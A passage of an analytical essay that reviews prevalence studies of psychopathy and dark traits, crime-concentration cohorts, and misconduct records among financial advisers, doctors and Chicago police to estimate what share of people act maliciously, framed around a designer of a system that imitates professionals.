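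The 12.9% for organisations matters most to a designer who plans to imitate professionals, but it is the weakest figure in the table. It comes from 668 people in three studies: 203 American managers and executives, whom raters scored with the PCL-R, and 261 Australian purchasing professionals and 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency, who filled in questionnaires. The study of purchasing professionals found the highest rate in the meta-analysis, 21%, using a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Since 6.7% of people would pass that threshold anyway, the result suggests that these professionals score higher than most people, but it doesn't mean that a fifth of them are psychopaths in Hare's sense.

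The three community samples with PCL-R ratings give much lower figures. Their rates at the full threshold for psychopathy were 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.9%, and the Spanish study gives a weighted average of 0.27%. This average may be slightly too low for the general population, because one sample consisted of Canadian men without borderline or antisocial personality disorder, which leaves out many of the men most likely to score highly.

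### British households

*Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population of Great Britain* (Coid, Yang and colleagues, 2009) is the most careful of the community studies. The researchers used the screening version of the PCL-R to assess 638 people aged 16 to 74 in England, Wales and Scotland. They estimated that 0.6% of the population scored 13 or more, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 1.6%. For the pension fund, that would be about six planners in 1,000, and plausibly from two to 16.

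The survey had two phases. In such surveys, a large sample first answers short screening questions, and researchers then interview a smaller group at length, usually choosing a larger share of the people whose answers suggested a problem. They correct for this by giving each person a weight. If a survey screens 10,000 people, flags 1,000 of them, and interviews 300 flagged people and 300 others, each flagged interviewee stands for about three people and each of the others stands for 30. This method finds more cases than interviewing 600 people chosen at random, but a single psychopath among the 300 unflagged interviewees adds 0.3 percentage points to the estimate, which is half of the British figure.

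Household surveys also leave out people in prison, where psychopathy is far more common. In the North American samples that Hare used to set norms for the PCL-R, 15.7% of male prisoners scored 30 or more. If 0.5% of adults are in prison and 16% of them reach that score, they add 0.08 percentage points to the national rate. That would nearly double the 0.1% of British householders who reached the screening version's full threshold of 18. A fund that recruits from the financial industry can ignore these prisoners, but they might matter for a model trained on everything people have written.

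People who refuse to take part are harder to account for. If 30% of those invited refuse, and the rate of psychopathy among them is three times the 0.6% found among those who accept, the true rate is just under 1%. Psychopathy would have to be far more common than that among those who refuse to raise the British result to 4.5%.

### Estimates since the meta-analysis

The 2022 Spanish study applied six definitions of psychopathy to the same 682 people to see how much the definition matters. The participants had filled in a general personality questionnaire with 30 scales for traits such as altruism, modesty and excitement-seeking. The researchers turned each definition into a list of these traits, and counted a trait as present if the person scored at least one standard deviation from the average in the relevant direction. For most definitions, clinical psychopathy required about 75% of the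 listed traits and subclinical psychopathy about 60%.

The clinical rates ranged from 0% to 1% and averaged 0.55%, while the subclinical rates ranged from 0.3% to 4.2% and averaged 1.65%. These rates are low partly because the definitions are strict. One definition required seven of nine traits. If the traits were independent and each occurred in 16% of people, fewer than one person in 10,000 would have seven or more. The actual figure was 0.6%, so the traits tend to occur together.

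The study found no significant difference between men and women, but it had so few cases that it could easily have missed one. Psychology students recruited the participants from their own relatives and friends, so the sample was not random. This is normal in the field, and 12 of the 15 studies in the meta-analysis also recruited whoever was available.

Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, used a questionnaire to measure boldness, meanness and disinhibition in 289 people who matched the American adult population demographically. Total scores followed a bell curve. Disinhibition and boldness were associated with criminal behaviour, but meanness, the part closest to malice, was not.

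### Diagnoses in large American surveys

The largest samples come from surveys of psychiatric diagnoses. The National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC) used interviews with 43,093 American adults. According to analyses of its data, around 4% of the population has antisocial personality disorder.

This diagnosis overlaps with psychopathy but is broader. Its usual criteria mostly concern conduct, such as repeated lawbreaking, lying, fighting and failing to pay debts, and they require serious behaviour problems before the age of 15. Psychopathy gives more weight to emotional traits, especially callousness and a lack of remorse. An impulsive man who drinks, gets into fights and keeps losing his job could qualify for the diagnosis without any wish to exploit people. A charming embezzler who behaved well as a child would not qualify, even though the embezzler's plan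 is the one that might score well on forecast profit.

Rates in NESARC can also depend heavily on how symptoms are counted. A diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder requires at least five of nine symptoms, such as a grandiose sense of importance. *What is malevolence?* reports that 6.2% of the sample qualify if at least one symptom has to cause social or occupational problems, but only 1.0% qualify if every symptom that counts towards the diagnosis has to cause distress or impairment. Both rules exclude narcissists whose symptoms cause them no trouble, and the post says these people may be the most worrying, because nothing holds them back from positions of power.

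### Dark traits and cruel answers

Since 2002, many psychologists have studied psychopathy together with narcissism and Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation) as the *dark triad*. Some add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, to make a tetrad. The questionnaires are short: the Dirty Dozen has four statements for each trait in the triad, and the Short Dark Tetrad has 28 for all four traits. Suevos-Rodríguez, Burgos-Benavides and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessment of the Dark Triad in the Prison Population* that measures of Machiavellianism and psychopathy share about 80% of their variance, so the short questionnaires barely distinguish the two.

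These scales give each person a score, so the share of people who "have" the trait depends on the threshold researchers choose. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes a community survey of 723 people in which 12% passed a screening threshold for psychopathic traits on the Dirty Dozen. The review cautions that such brief measures cannot diagnose anyone.

Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed in 2018 that the dark traits have a common core, because people who score highly on one tend to score highly on the others. They called this core the *dark factor*, or D, by analogy with the general factor of intelligence. People with a high D pursue their own interests at other people's expense, sometimes harm others just for the sake of it, and hold beliefs that justify this behavior. D is closer to malice than a psychopathy score that includes boldness, and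 it covers spiteful and vengeful people whom a psychopathy checklist might miss.

The largest public data set on D has answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a 16-statement questionnaire. *What is malevolence?* reports how many chose openly cruel or callous answers:

| Answer | Total | Chose the strongest option |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a punch if someone they disliked would get two | 21.1% | 7.7% |
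| Would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| Would not be very uncomfortable hurting people | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Does not find it hard to see someone suffering | 11.4% | 3.8% |

These percentages are far higher than the rates of psychopathy, but they don't mean that a sixth of the fund's planners would enjoy ruining pensioners. "Some people" could refer to a murderer or a violent former husband. Many people believe in revenge without being cruel in general. In a large German survey in 2021, about 12% said they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong. The two callous answers are probably more relevant to a pension fund, because a planner who isn't bothered by hurting people has one less reason to leave the money alone.

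Consistently dark answers are less common. On the website where anyone can take the D questionnaire, about 3% of visitors average at least 4 out of 5. A person who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every kind one scores 4. People choose to visit the site, so the 3% is not an estimate for the general population.

### Careless, joking and dishonest answers

Some people click through a questionnaire without reading it, which inflates rare answers much more than common ones. Suppose that 1% of attentive respondents agree with a cruel statement, and that 5% of all respondents pick one of the five options at random. Two of the five options express agreement, so the random answers add 2 percentage points, and the measured rate is about 3% instead of 1%. If 30% of attentive respondents agreed, the measured rate would be about 30.5%.

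The share of people who answer at random may be higher than 5% in some online samples. *Social exclusion evokes different psychophysiological responses in individuals*, a laboratory study that recruited through an online screening, excluded about 15% of 1,612 volunteers because their answers to a psychopathy questionnaire were too inconsistent. If 15% of people answered at random, a view that 1% of attentive people hold would appear to be held by nearly 7% of the sample.

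How much careless answers inflate the rate also depends on the scoring rule. The student studies that required a score of 3 or more on at least eight of 16 statements gave respondents four options, so someone who answers at random has a 50% chance of scoring 3 or more on each statement and a 60% chance of counting as a psychopath. If 5% of the students did this, they would add 3 percentage points to the rate. By contrast, someone who answers at random would almost never average 4 out of 5 across the 16 D statements, so carelessness cannot explain the 3% on the website. Some of it might come from visitors who give villainous answers for fun or to see what result a villain gets.

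*What is malevolence?* considers the possibility that about 4% of the people in the large D data set answered insincerely. If all of them had strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, removing them would cut the total share who agreed from 16.7% to about 13%, and the share who strongly agreed from 6.4% to 2.5%.

Dishonesty usually has the opposite effect, since most people would rather not look cruel. According to the post, self-reports therefore tend to understate dark traits, and questionnaires are close to useless for finding the worst people when something important depends on the result. People have little to gain by lying on an anonymous survey, but someone applying to manage a pension fund has a great deal to gain, and a manipulative applicant is presumably better than most at guessing which answers the fund wants. There is no reason to expect the understatement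 to cancel out the effect of carelessness, because the two errors come from different people and their sizes vary from one survey to the next.

### Where to draw the line

The evidence mostly suggests that psychopathy is a continuum rather than a distinct condition that people either have or lack, so there is probably no correct threshold for better research to find. Statistical methods designed to detect a separate category generally haven't found one, including in the PCL-R scores of 4,865 male prisoners, 19% of whom scored 30 or more. This is stronger evidence than a bell curve in an ordinary sample, which may include too few psychopathic people to reveal a separate group. Among Berluti and colleagues' 289 respondents, a group that made up 1% of the population would have had about three members, too few to produce a visible bump in the scores.

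These traits lie on a continuum, so the threshold for counting someone as having them is a choice. Small changes to it have the largest proportional effect on the rate in the tail, where few people score. On a bell curve, 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above the average, 2.3% are more than two above, and 0.1% are more than three above. In the British survey, raising the threshold from 13 to 18 reduces the rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. In the Spanish study, requiring seven of nine traits gives a rate of 0.6%, and requiring only five gives 4.8%. Among people who have committed homicide, whose scores are much higher to begin with, raising the PCL-R threshold from 25 to 30 only lowers the rate from 34.4% to 27.8%.

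A designer who used one of these rates as the malicious share would get a very different estimate of the risk depending on which rate they chose. Suppose that everyone above the threshold submits a malicious plan, that nobody else does, and that the fund keeps the top 1% of plans. In the worst case, where malicious plans score highest, 10% of the selected plans are malicious at a rate of 0.1%, 60% at a rate of 0.6%, and all of them at a rate of 4.5%. But moving the threshold doesn't change what any planner would do with the money. To estimate the malicious share, the fund would need to know how often people at each level of these traits do serious harm.

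## Crime records and self-reports: how concentrated serious harm is

Criminal records are a more direct guide to harm than personality tests, and they consistently show that a small share of people account for most recorded crime. Part of this concentration would arise by chance even if everyone were equally likely to offend. The people with the most recorded crimes also may not be the greatest threat to, for example, a pension fund.

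### Sweden's persistent offenders

The largest study comes from Sweden, where researchers can use each resident's identification number to link court records to hospital and school records. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime*, followed 2,393,765 people born in the country from 1958 to 1980. They counted each person's convictions for violent crime between 1973 and 2004, from age 15, when criminal responsibility begins. Violent crime included homicide, assault, robbery, threats, kidnapping and arson, but the researchers left out sexual offences because these may have different causes.

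| Violent convictions | People | Share of population | Share of violent convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300,123 | 96.1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

3.9% of people had at least one violent conviction. The 1.0% who had three or more, whom Falk and colleagues call persistent offenders, accounted for 63.2% of the 234,383 convictions.

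These are shares of people, whereas the malicious share *p* is a share of actions. The cohort lived roughly 48 million person-years between age 15 and the end of the study, with about one violent conviction for every 200 of those years. Persistent offenders averaged six convictions each over about two decades. Even if they committed ten violent acts for every conviction, they committed only three a year and spent nearly all the rest of their time doing what other people do. A system that copies one randomly chosen action is therefore much less likely to copy a violent one than the 1% figure might suggest.

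The counts in Falk and colleagues' study imply that ending every violent career at the third conviction would prevent 32% of violent convictions, the share that were a person's fourth or later. They report 53%, but that figure includes the first three convictions of people who had four or more, which this policy would not prevent. A designer who plans to remove people from the base distribution once they have a record would run into the same limit, because many harmful acts happen before the person committing them has a long record.

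### Philadelphia, Dunedin and a review of the field

A 1972 study by Wolfgang, Figlio and Sellin made the idea of the chronic offender famous. It followed 9,945 boys born in 1945 and living in Philadelphia from age 10 to 18. In *The 1945 and 1958 Birth Cohorts*, Wolfgang, Figlio and Tracy (1982) report that 35% of the boys had at least one recorded offence. The 627 boys with five or more made up 6.3% of the cohort and 18% of the offenders, and they accounted for 52% of the 10,214 offences. Most of these offences were minor, and only about 37% involved any injury, theft or damage.

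Studies of other cohorts have found the same result. Among Philadelphia boys born in 1958, 7.5% had at least five arrests and committed 61% of the offences, according to Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1990), in *Chronic Juvenile Offender*. *Early Precursors of Frequent Offending* notes that in Racine, Wisconsin, 7% of a cohort of 1,300 children born in 1942 accounted for 51% of all police contacts up to age 32.

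Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2016), in *Childhood forecasting of a small segment of the population*, studied a wider range of burdens on society in a cohort of 1,037 people from Dunedin, New Zealand, born in 1972 and 1973. One group, 22% of the cohort, accounted for 81% of its criminal convictions (quoted by the blogger Neuroskeptic in *Discover* magazine) and 78% of its prescriptions (from the longer extract in Bownds (2017), *An individual's ultimate economic burden can be forecast in childhood*). Being ill has nothing to do with malice, so whatever puts people in this group must be broader than a wish to do harm.

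Risks in early childhood, including poor brain health at age three, predicted with large effect sizes who would belong to the group. Neuroskeptic rejects a news report's claim that brain tests can therefore determine which toddlers will become criminals. A measure can misclassify many individuals even when its average differs a lot between two groups.

Martinez, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Ravenous wolves revisited*, collected 73 studies of how crime is distributed among people. They used 15 of these to work out the full distribution for whole populations, and 27 to work it out for offenders alone. The most criminal 10% of a population account for about 66% of its crime, and the most criminal 10% of offenders account for about 41%. For the top 20%, the figures are roughly 80% and 58%. The results differ little between young people and adults, or between the United States and other countries.

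Martinez and colleagues found most of their studies by searching works that cite the 1972 Philadelphia book, so their sample probably favours research by people already interested in chronic offenders. But the Swedish data, which they did not analyse, give almost the same result. The 10% of violent offenders with the most convictions account for 40% of the convictions.

### What chance alone would produce

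If 100 crimes were spread at random over 1,000 people, at most 10% of the people would have committed all of the crime, even though nobody was more inclined to crime than anyone else. *More places than crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2017) raises this problem for studies of where crime happens, and argues that researchers should not compare observed concentration with perfect equality when there are fewer crimes than places. The same applies when there are fewer crimes than people.

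A better comparison is the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how often an event happens to each person if everyone faces the same risk and one event doesn't affect the next. If the average number of events per person is λ, the chance that someone has exactly *k* of them is

*e*^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

Swedes in the study averaged 0.098 violent convictions each. If everyone had been equally likely to get one, 9.3% would have had at least one conviction, rather than the actual 3.9%, and about 350 people would have had three or more, rather than 24,342.

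The same method gives a chance baseline for the shares:

| Group | Actual share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of Swedes, by violent convictions | 63% | 15% |
| Top 10% of Swedish violent offenders | 40% | 20% |
| Top 6.3% of Philadelphia boys, by offences | 52% | 21% |

The second row needs a different calculation because everyone in that group has at least one conviction by definition. The calculation gives each of the 93,642 offenders one conviction and distributes the other 140,741 among them at random. Fewer than one offender would then be expected to reach 11 convictions, but 2,812 did.

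Chance therefore accounts for a noticeable part of the headline figures, but most of the concentration is real. Crime is also less concentrated among offenders than in the population as a whole. The statistic that 1% of people commit 63% of violent crime reflects both how few people have any violent conviction and how many convictions some of those people have.

People may differ from the start in how likely they are to offend. Or everyone may start out alike, but a first conviction makes a second more likely because the person loses a job and honest friends. Both processes can produce exactly the same distribution of totals, so the totals can't distinguish between them. In Sweden, 44% of people with one violent conviction went on to get a second, 59% of those with two got a third, and about 90% of those with 11 got another. This could mean that people become more violent with each conviction,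 or just that less violent people stop getting convicted sooner, so the most violent make up more of each successive group.

Researchers can also model different kinds of people directly. *Measuring the distribution of crime and its concentration* does this for victims with a mixture model, which treats a population as several groups, each with its own underlying rate. The same approach should work for offenders.

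In *Compared to What?*, Eck, Lee and colleagues (2017) find that crime is about as concentrated among places as among offenders or victims, and no more concentrated than many things unrelated to crime. Since places can't be malicious, a concentrated pattern is weak evidence that a malicious type of person is behind it.

Small samples can easily miss persistent offenders. A random sample of 100 Swedes from the study has a 36% chance of including none.

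### What convictions miss

Many violent acts never lead to a conviction. Falk and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that official data are still a rough guide to actual violence. They point out that using a different data source changes the measured amount of violence but not how strongly violence is associated with other things. This is reassuring about findings on risk factors such as drug use, but it doesn't settle how concentrated violence is, because undetected crime can make violence look either more or less concentrated than it is.

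Suppose that 100 people commit one violent act each, and ten people commit ten each. The repeat offenders are 9% of all offenders and commit half of the acts. If each act has a 10% chance of leading to a conviction, courts will convict about ten of the one-time offenders and six or seven of the repeat offenders. In conviction records, repeat offenders would therefore make up about 40% of offenders, although their share of convictions would still be about half.

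Now suppose the police watch people they already know, so that the chance of conviction doubles to 20% after a first conviction. The repeat offenders' share of convictions rises to about 57%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. If instead half of the repeat offenders are careful enough never to get caught, and police treat everyone else alike, the share falls to a third, and the conviction records omit the careful offenders who, like the competent embezzler, matter most to the pension fund.

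Records also reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. In the 1945 Philadelphia cohort, 50% of nonwhite boys had a recorded offence, compared with 29% of white boys, and the gap was proportionally wider for chronic offending (14% and 3%). Police records alone can't show how much of this gap comes from the boys' conduct rather than from policing. Swedish conviction records are less distorted by plea bargaining, since Sweden doesn't allow bargains that turn a violent charge into a nonviolent conviction.

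Researchers can also measure crime without police or court records by asking people what they have done. Martinez and colleagues cite comparisons suggesting that self-reports and official records give different pictures of how many people offend and how often. But none of the self-report studies of whole populations reported a distribution complete enough for their analysis, so their estimate that the top 10% of people account for 66% of crime comes entirely from official records.

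Self-reports avoid the bias of selective policing, but they are very sensitive to a few false answers. Suppose 1,000 men fill in an anonymous survey. Fifty truthfully report one assault each, and five others falsely claim 20 each as a joke. The survey would record 150 assaults, two-thirds of them from 0.5% of the men. Careless or joking answers distort concentration much more than the share of people who have ever offended, which in this example rises only from 5% to 5.5%. As with questionnaires about traits, people who hide the truth push the results the other way.

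To learn whether repeat offending lasts, researchers also have to ask when the offences happened or survey the same people repeatedly. Otherwise they can't tell whether a man who reports five assaults committed all of them in one drunken summer when he was 19, or one every few years until he was 40. In the first case, he might be harmless by the time he has a responsible job, such as helping to manage a pension fund.

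### Frequent offences and serious ones

A count of convictions gives a murder the same weight as a punch in a bar. If the most frequent offenders commit mainly minor offences, harm might be less concentrated than crime.

In the 1945 Philadelphia cohort, the most serious types of offence seem to have been more concentrated among chronic offenders than offences overall. Chronic offenders committed 52% of all offences, but 71% of the murders, 73% of the rapes, 82% of the robberies and 70% of the aggravated assaults. Wolfgang and colleagues also scored the seriousness of each offence by the injury, theft and damage involved. By this measure, the chronic offenders' typical offence was about as serious as that of boys with two to four offences, so the chronic offenders did more harm mainly because they offended more often. In both groups, nearly nine in ten offences scored below 300, and about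 1% scored 1,000 or more.

The difference was larger among boys born in 1958. Of the chronic offenders' offences, 27% scored at least 1,000, compared with 19% for boys with two to four offences and 23% for the whole cohort. Chronic offenders committed 61% of all offences, so they committed roughly 70% of those scoring at least 1,000.

In the Swedish study, by contrast, persistent offenders accounted for a slightly smaller share of convictions for aggravated violence (59.5%) than of all violent convictions (63.2%). Aggravated violence here covers murder, manslaughter, aggravated assault and aggravated robbery. Prison may partly explain the difference. A man who kills someone at 20 and spends the next 15 years in prison has little opportunity to reach three convictions, so the study classes him with people who got into one or two fights. Falk and colleagues had no data on the sentences people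 served, so they couldn't check how often this happened.

These figures are of little use for estimating who causes the harm from the very worst acts. If severity is heavy-tailed, a group's share of total harm depends heavily on whether its members committed the few worst acts. Suppose a country records 1,000 violent acts, persistent offenders commit 63% of them, and a single massacre causes half of the total harm, with the rest spread evenly over the other acts. Persistent offenders then account for about 82% of the harm if one of them committed the massacre, but only about 32% if someone with no record did. The conviction counts would be nearly identical in the two cases.

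More years of data would improve estimates of the average harm per attack, but slowly. If the number of people harmed per attack follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the average is finite and the worst 1% of attacks account for about 22% of the people harmed. But the variance is infinite for any α up to 2, so a single new attack can greatly raise the average calculated from past attacks.

### Are the few malicious?

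Someone can hurt many people because they are callous, but also because they are young, drunk or addicted. Psychopathy is the malicious trait researchers have studied most in connection with violence. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, reviewed 33 meta-analyses and combined results from ten of them, covering about 77,000 people in total. Its measures of dangerousness included reoffending, misconduct in institutions, and aggression in questionnaires and laboratory tests.

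The overall correlation between psychopathy scores and dangerousness was 0.28 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.34), where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean perfect prediction. Gillespie and colleagues note that this is similar to the correlation for a criminal history, and only slightly below the correlations for tools that professionals use to assess the risk of violence. Still, psychopathy scores account for only about 8% of the variation in dangerousness.

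There are reasons to treat the figure cautiously. Results varied a lot between studies, and Gillespie and colleagues rated 21 of the 33 meta-analyses as low in quality, although excluding those barely changed the combined estimate. Some measures of psychopathy also include past antisocial conduct, so part of the correlation is built into the measure. The correlation was higher when people rated their own psychopathy (0.34) than when clinicians did (0.21). This may be because the same people often reported their own aggression too, and someone who likes to sound tough will score highly on both. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Gillespie and colleagues cite longitudinal research suggesting that antisocial behaviour may lead to psychopathic traits more than the reverse.

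Suppose that psychopathy and dangerousness both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.28. Of the 1% of people with the highest psychopathy scores, about 5% would also be among the most dangerous 1%. That is five times what chance would produce, but about 95% of the most dangerous 1% would still not be among the most psychopathic 1%. The exact figures are only illustrative, because violence is much more skewed than a bell curve.

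Psychopaths are rare, which limits how much violence they can account for. In the British household survey, 0.6% of people passed the lower threshold for psychopathic traits. If they were ten times as violent as everyone else, they would commit about 6% of all violence, and if they were 50 times as violent, 23%. They would have to be nearly 300 times as violent to commit 63%, the share that persistent offenders commit in Sweden. Psychopathy in this strict sense therefore probably does not explain most of the concentration of violence, though milder callousness might explain more.

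The Swedish hospital records suggest that drugs and alcohol are a bigger factor:

| Violent convictions | Substance use disorder | Personality disorder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 or 2 | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| 3 to 10 | 31.5% | 8.8% |
| 11 or more | 59.7% | 22.2% |

Assuming people with a diagnosis have as many convictions as others in the same row, those with a substance use disorder account for about 30% of all violent convictions, and those with a personality disorder for about 9%. Both figures are probably too low, because the registers include only diagnoses made during a hospital stay, and few people go into hospital for a personality disorder. The two groups also overlap. The personality disorder category covers every type, including some that may make violence less likely, so it is a poor measure of malice.

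Falk and colleagues also compared persistent offenders with people who had one or two violent convictions, taking 15 characteristics into account at once. The odds of being a persistent offender were 2.3 times as high for people with a personality disorder, 1.9 times as high for people with a substance use disorder, and 2.5 times as high for men. The records don't show whether a diagnosis came before or after the violence, so some people may have started drinking heavily because of how prison affected their lives.

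The most frequent offenders also tend to start young. Among people with 11 or more violent convictions, 60% got their first before turning 19, compared with 27% of those with one or two. A first conviction before 19 doubled the odds of becoming a persistent offender. This is partly because someone who starts at 16 has more years in which to collect three convictions than someone who starts at 30. The study ended when its youngest members, born in 1980, were 24, so those first convicted at that age had almost no time to get another conviction.

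People with 11 or more violent convictions also averaged about 51 convictions for other crimes, and 93% had a conviction for theft. Most had been in trouble with the law since adolescence and had a serious drug or alcohol problem. Their assaults count as malicious, but few of them would ever be hired for a position of trust, such as managing other people's pensions.

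## Misconduct records in jobs that give trust and access

Financial advisers, doctors and police officers have passed a selection process that most of Sweden's persistent offenders would fail, and their jobs give them power over other people's money, health or liberty. An AI system with broad access would be in a similar position, so misconduct in these jobs is better evidence about the risk than general crime. The records leave out misconduct that victims and employers don't notice, and they mix dishonesty with incompetence.

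### Advisers, doctors and police officers

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied about 1.2 million people who worked as registered financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Advisers must disclose customer disputes, regulatory actions, criminal cases and similar events to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. The researchers counted six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including disputes that ended in a payment to the customer.

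*Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) analysed 66,426 malpractice claims paid between 2005 and 2014. *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated* (Chalfin and Kaplan, 2020) used five years of complaints against 11,283 Chicago police officers. The table covers the 2,566 complaints about the use of force.

| | Financial advisers | Doctors | Chicago police |
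|---|---|---|---|
| Share with any record | 7.3% over a career | about 6% in ten years | 16% in five years |
| Share of the total due to the worst few | at least 43%, from about 2% of advisers | 32%, from 1% of doctors | 26%, from 2% of officers |
| Share expected by chance | about 26% | about 17% | 18% |
| Repetition | 27% of those with a record have two or more entries | 16% of those with a paid claim had two or more | 26% of the worst 2% in their first 18 months were in the worst 10% over the next decade |

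Some of these figures are calculated from the published results. Egan and colleagues don't report what share of misconduct the worst advisers account for, but nearly 8% of currently registered advisers have a record, and 27% of those have at least two entries. So about 2% of advisers must account for at least 43% of the entries. The figures expected by chance for advisers and doctors come from the same Poisson method as the Swedish ones, while Chalfin and Kaplan got theirs by repeatedly reassigning complaints to officers at random.

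In all three jobs, misconduct is more concentrated than chance would produce, but less concentrated than violent crime. Doctors average about 0.08 paid claims each and Swedes about 0.1 violent convictions, so the two groups are reasonably comparable. The top 1% of doctors have about twice the share of paid claims that chance would give them, while the top 1% of Swedes have about four times the share of violent convictions that chance would give them.

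### Dishonest advisers and unsuitable advice

About 0.6% of advisers get a new misconduct entry each year. In the year after an entry, the chance of another is 11%. That chance falls to roughly 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth, which is still more than double the 0.6% overall rate.

Some apparent repeat offences may be a single offence recorded twice, for example when a customer files a complaint in one year and the firm dismisses the adviser over it in the next. Egan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it can't explain an effect that lasts nine years. Double recording could still inflate the 27% figure, which counts entries. They compare the 27% with the 2% they would expect by chance, but their calculation allows only 3.6 more years of work after the first entry. Over 11 years, the average adviser's experience, chance would produce about 6%, which is still far below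 27%.

Not all of this misconduct is malicious. Of the misconduct entries that give a reason, 21% cite unsuitable investments, 18% misrepresentation, 15% unauthorized activity, 8% fraud and 6% negligence, and an entry can cite several. Counting only fraud gives a much lower malicious share than counting misrepresentation as well. Some of the less dramatic categories probably belong in the count too, since an adviser who trades excessively in a client's account to collect the fees is malicious in the same sense as an embezzler.

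Settlement amounts are heavy-tailed, or close to it. The median is $40,000 and the mean is about $550,000. If the logarithms of the settlements followed a bell curve with that median and mean, the largest 1% of settlements would account for about half of all the money, and the standard deviation would be $7.6 million. The actual standard deviation is even larger, at $9.3 million. The number of advisers who misbehave is therefore a poor measure of how much their clients lose.

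Misconduct rates also vary widely between firms, which matters to a designer who plans to imitate professionals. Nearly one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record in 2015, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Firms do punish misconduct, and about half of advisers leave their firm within a year of a new misconduct entry. But 44% of those who leave find another advisory job within a year, often at a firm where more of their colleagues have records. About three-quarters of advisers with a new entry are still in the industry a year later, so a current job as an adviser is weak evidence that someone has been vetted well.

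### Doctors who pay twice

Malpractice claims that end in a payment are about as concentrated among American doctors as misconduct is among financial advisers. Egan and colleagues suggest that malpractice is much less concentrated, because it affects more than half of doctors at some point, but the source they cite counts doctors who have ever been sued. Far fewer have had a claim that ended in a payment.

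A paid claim is mainly evidence of negligence, but sometimes it only reflects a risky job. Neurosurgeons are four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another claim after their first. Boodman (2016), a journalist who covered the study, reports the objection that some doctors take on riskier patients and procedures. Studdert agreed but said this didn't explain the whole pattern, and that the obvious explanation was substandard care.

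*Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) tested how well past claims predict later ones for all 881,876 licensed doctors in the US. Of the doctors with no paid claims from 2009 to 2013, 3.3% had at least one in the next five years. The figure was 12.4% for doctors with one earlier claim, 22.4% for those with two and 37% for those with three or more. The pattern was the same in states that publish paid claims and states that don't, so lawyers seeking out doctors with a bad record don't seem to be the cause. Hyman and colleagues add that some doctors may attract claims because they communicate badly with patients, which the data can't distinguish from a lack of technical skill.

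Past claims are a strong warning sign, but 83% of the 33,589 doctors with a paid claim in the second period had none in the first. A health system that removed all of the roughly 40,000 doctors with a claim in the first period would still have most of the doctors who had one in the second.

### Removing Chicago's worst officers

A common estimate is that 2% of American police officers account for half of all known misconduct. If that were true and the officers were easy to identify, a department could halve its misconduct by replacing one officer in 50. Chalfin and Kaplan tested this idea by simulating what would have happened if Chicago had dismissed the officers who drew the most complaints early in their careers.

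One study ranked police officers hired from 2000 to 2007 who were still on the force in 2017 by the complaints they received during their 18-month probation. It estimated that replacing the worst 10% with officers from the middle fifth of the ranking would have prevented only 6% of force complaints over the next ten years. Replacing the worst 2% would have prevented 2%. If the department waited five years before ranking its officers, replacing the worst 10% would prevent 16% of later force complaints, but those officers would already have had five years to hurt people.

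Replacing the officers with the most early complaints has a small effect because their later records weren't very different from other officers'. Officers at the 90th percentile of the early ranking averaged 2.76 force complaints over the next decade, and officers at the median averaged 1.67. Suppose a tenth of the force has the higher average and everyone else has the lower one, for an overall average of 1.78. Replacing that tenth with median officers would prevent 0.11 complaints per officer, or about 6%.

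The simulation could err in either direction. It excludes officers who left before 2017, perhaps including some of the worst. Less than 0.2% of officers are dismissed each year, but over a decade that could add up to nearly 2% of the force. Chalfin and Kaplan also couldn't see which duties officers had. An officer who spends a whole career on night patrol in a violent district may get many complaints in both periods because of the job, which would make past complaints look more predictive of bad character than they are. In addition, some complaints are unjustified, and many people who could complain never do.

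In the Chicago data, a few officers get far more complaints than most, but partly by chance, and early complaints are a poor way to identify them. The data support only a weak version of the claim that a few "bad apples" cause most of the trouble, and they are evidence against the claim that removing those officers would solve it.

A 2019 study by Rozema and Schanzenbach gives the idea more support. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the 1% of Chicago officers with the most civilian allegations generated almost five times as many payouts in civil rights lawsuits, and four times the damages. Officers below roughly the 80th to 90th percentile for allegations differed little from those with none. The two studies are compatible, because even if the worst 1% generate five times as many payouts per officer as their colleagues, they generate only about 5% of the total. Replacing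 those 120 officers would have saved the city over $6 million in about five years, which is well worth doing, but would have left most of the problem in place. A designer who deletes known offenders from a base distribution should expect a similar result.

### Why insiders do it

None of these records shows what the person wanted. To study motives, researchers mostly rely on collections of cases about *insiders*, people who harm an organisation through access it gave them. The *Insider Threat Study* by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT includes former employees, such as someone whose password still works after they are fired.

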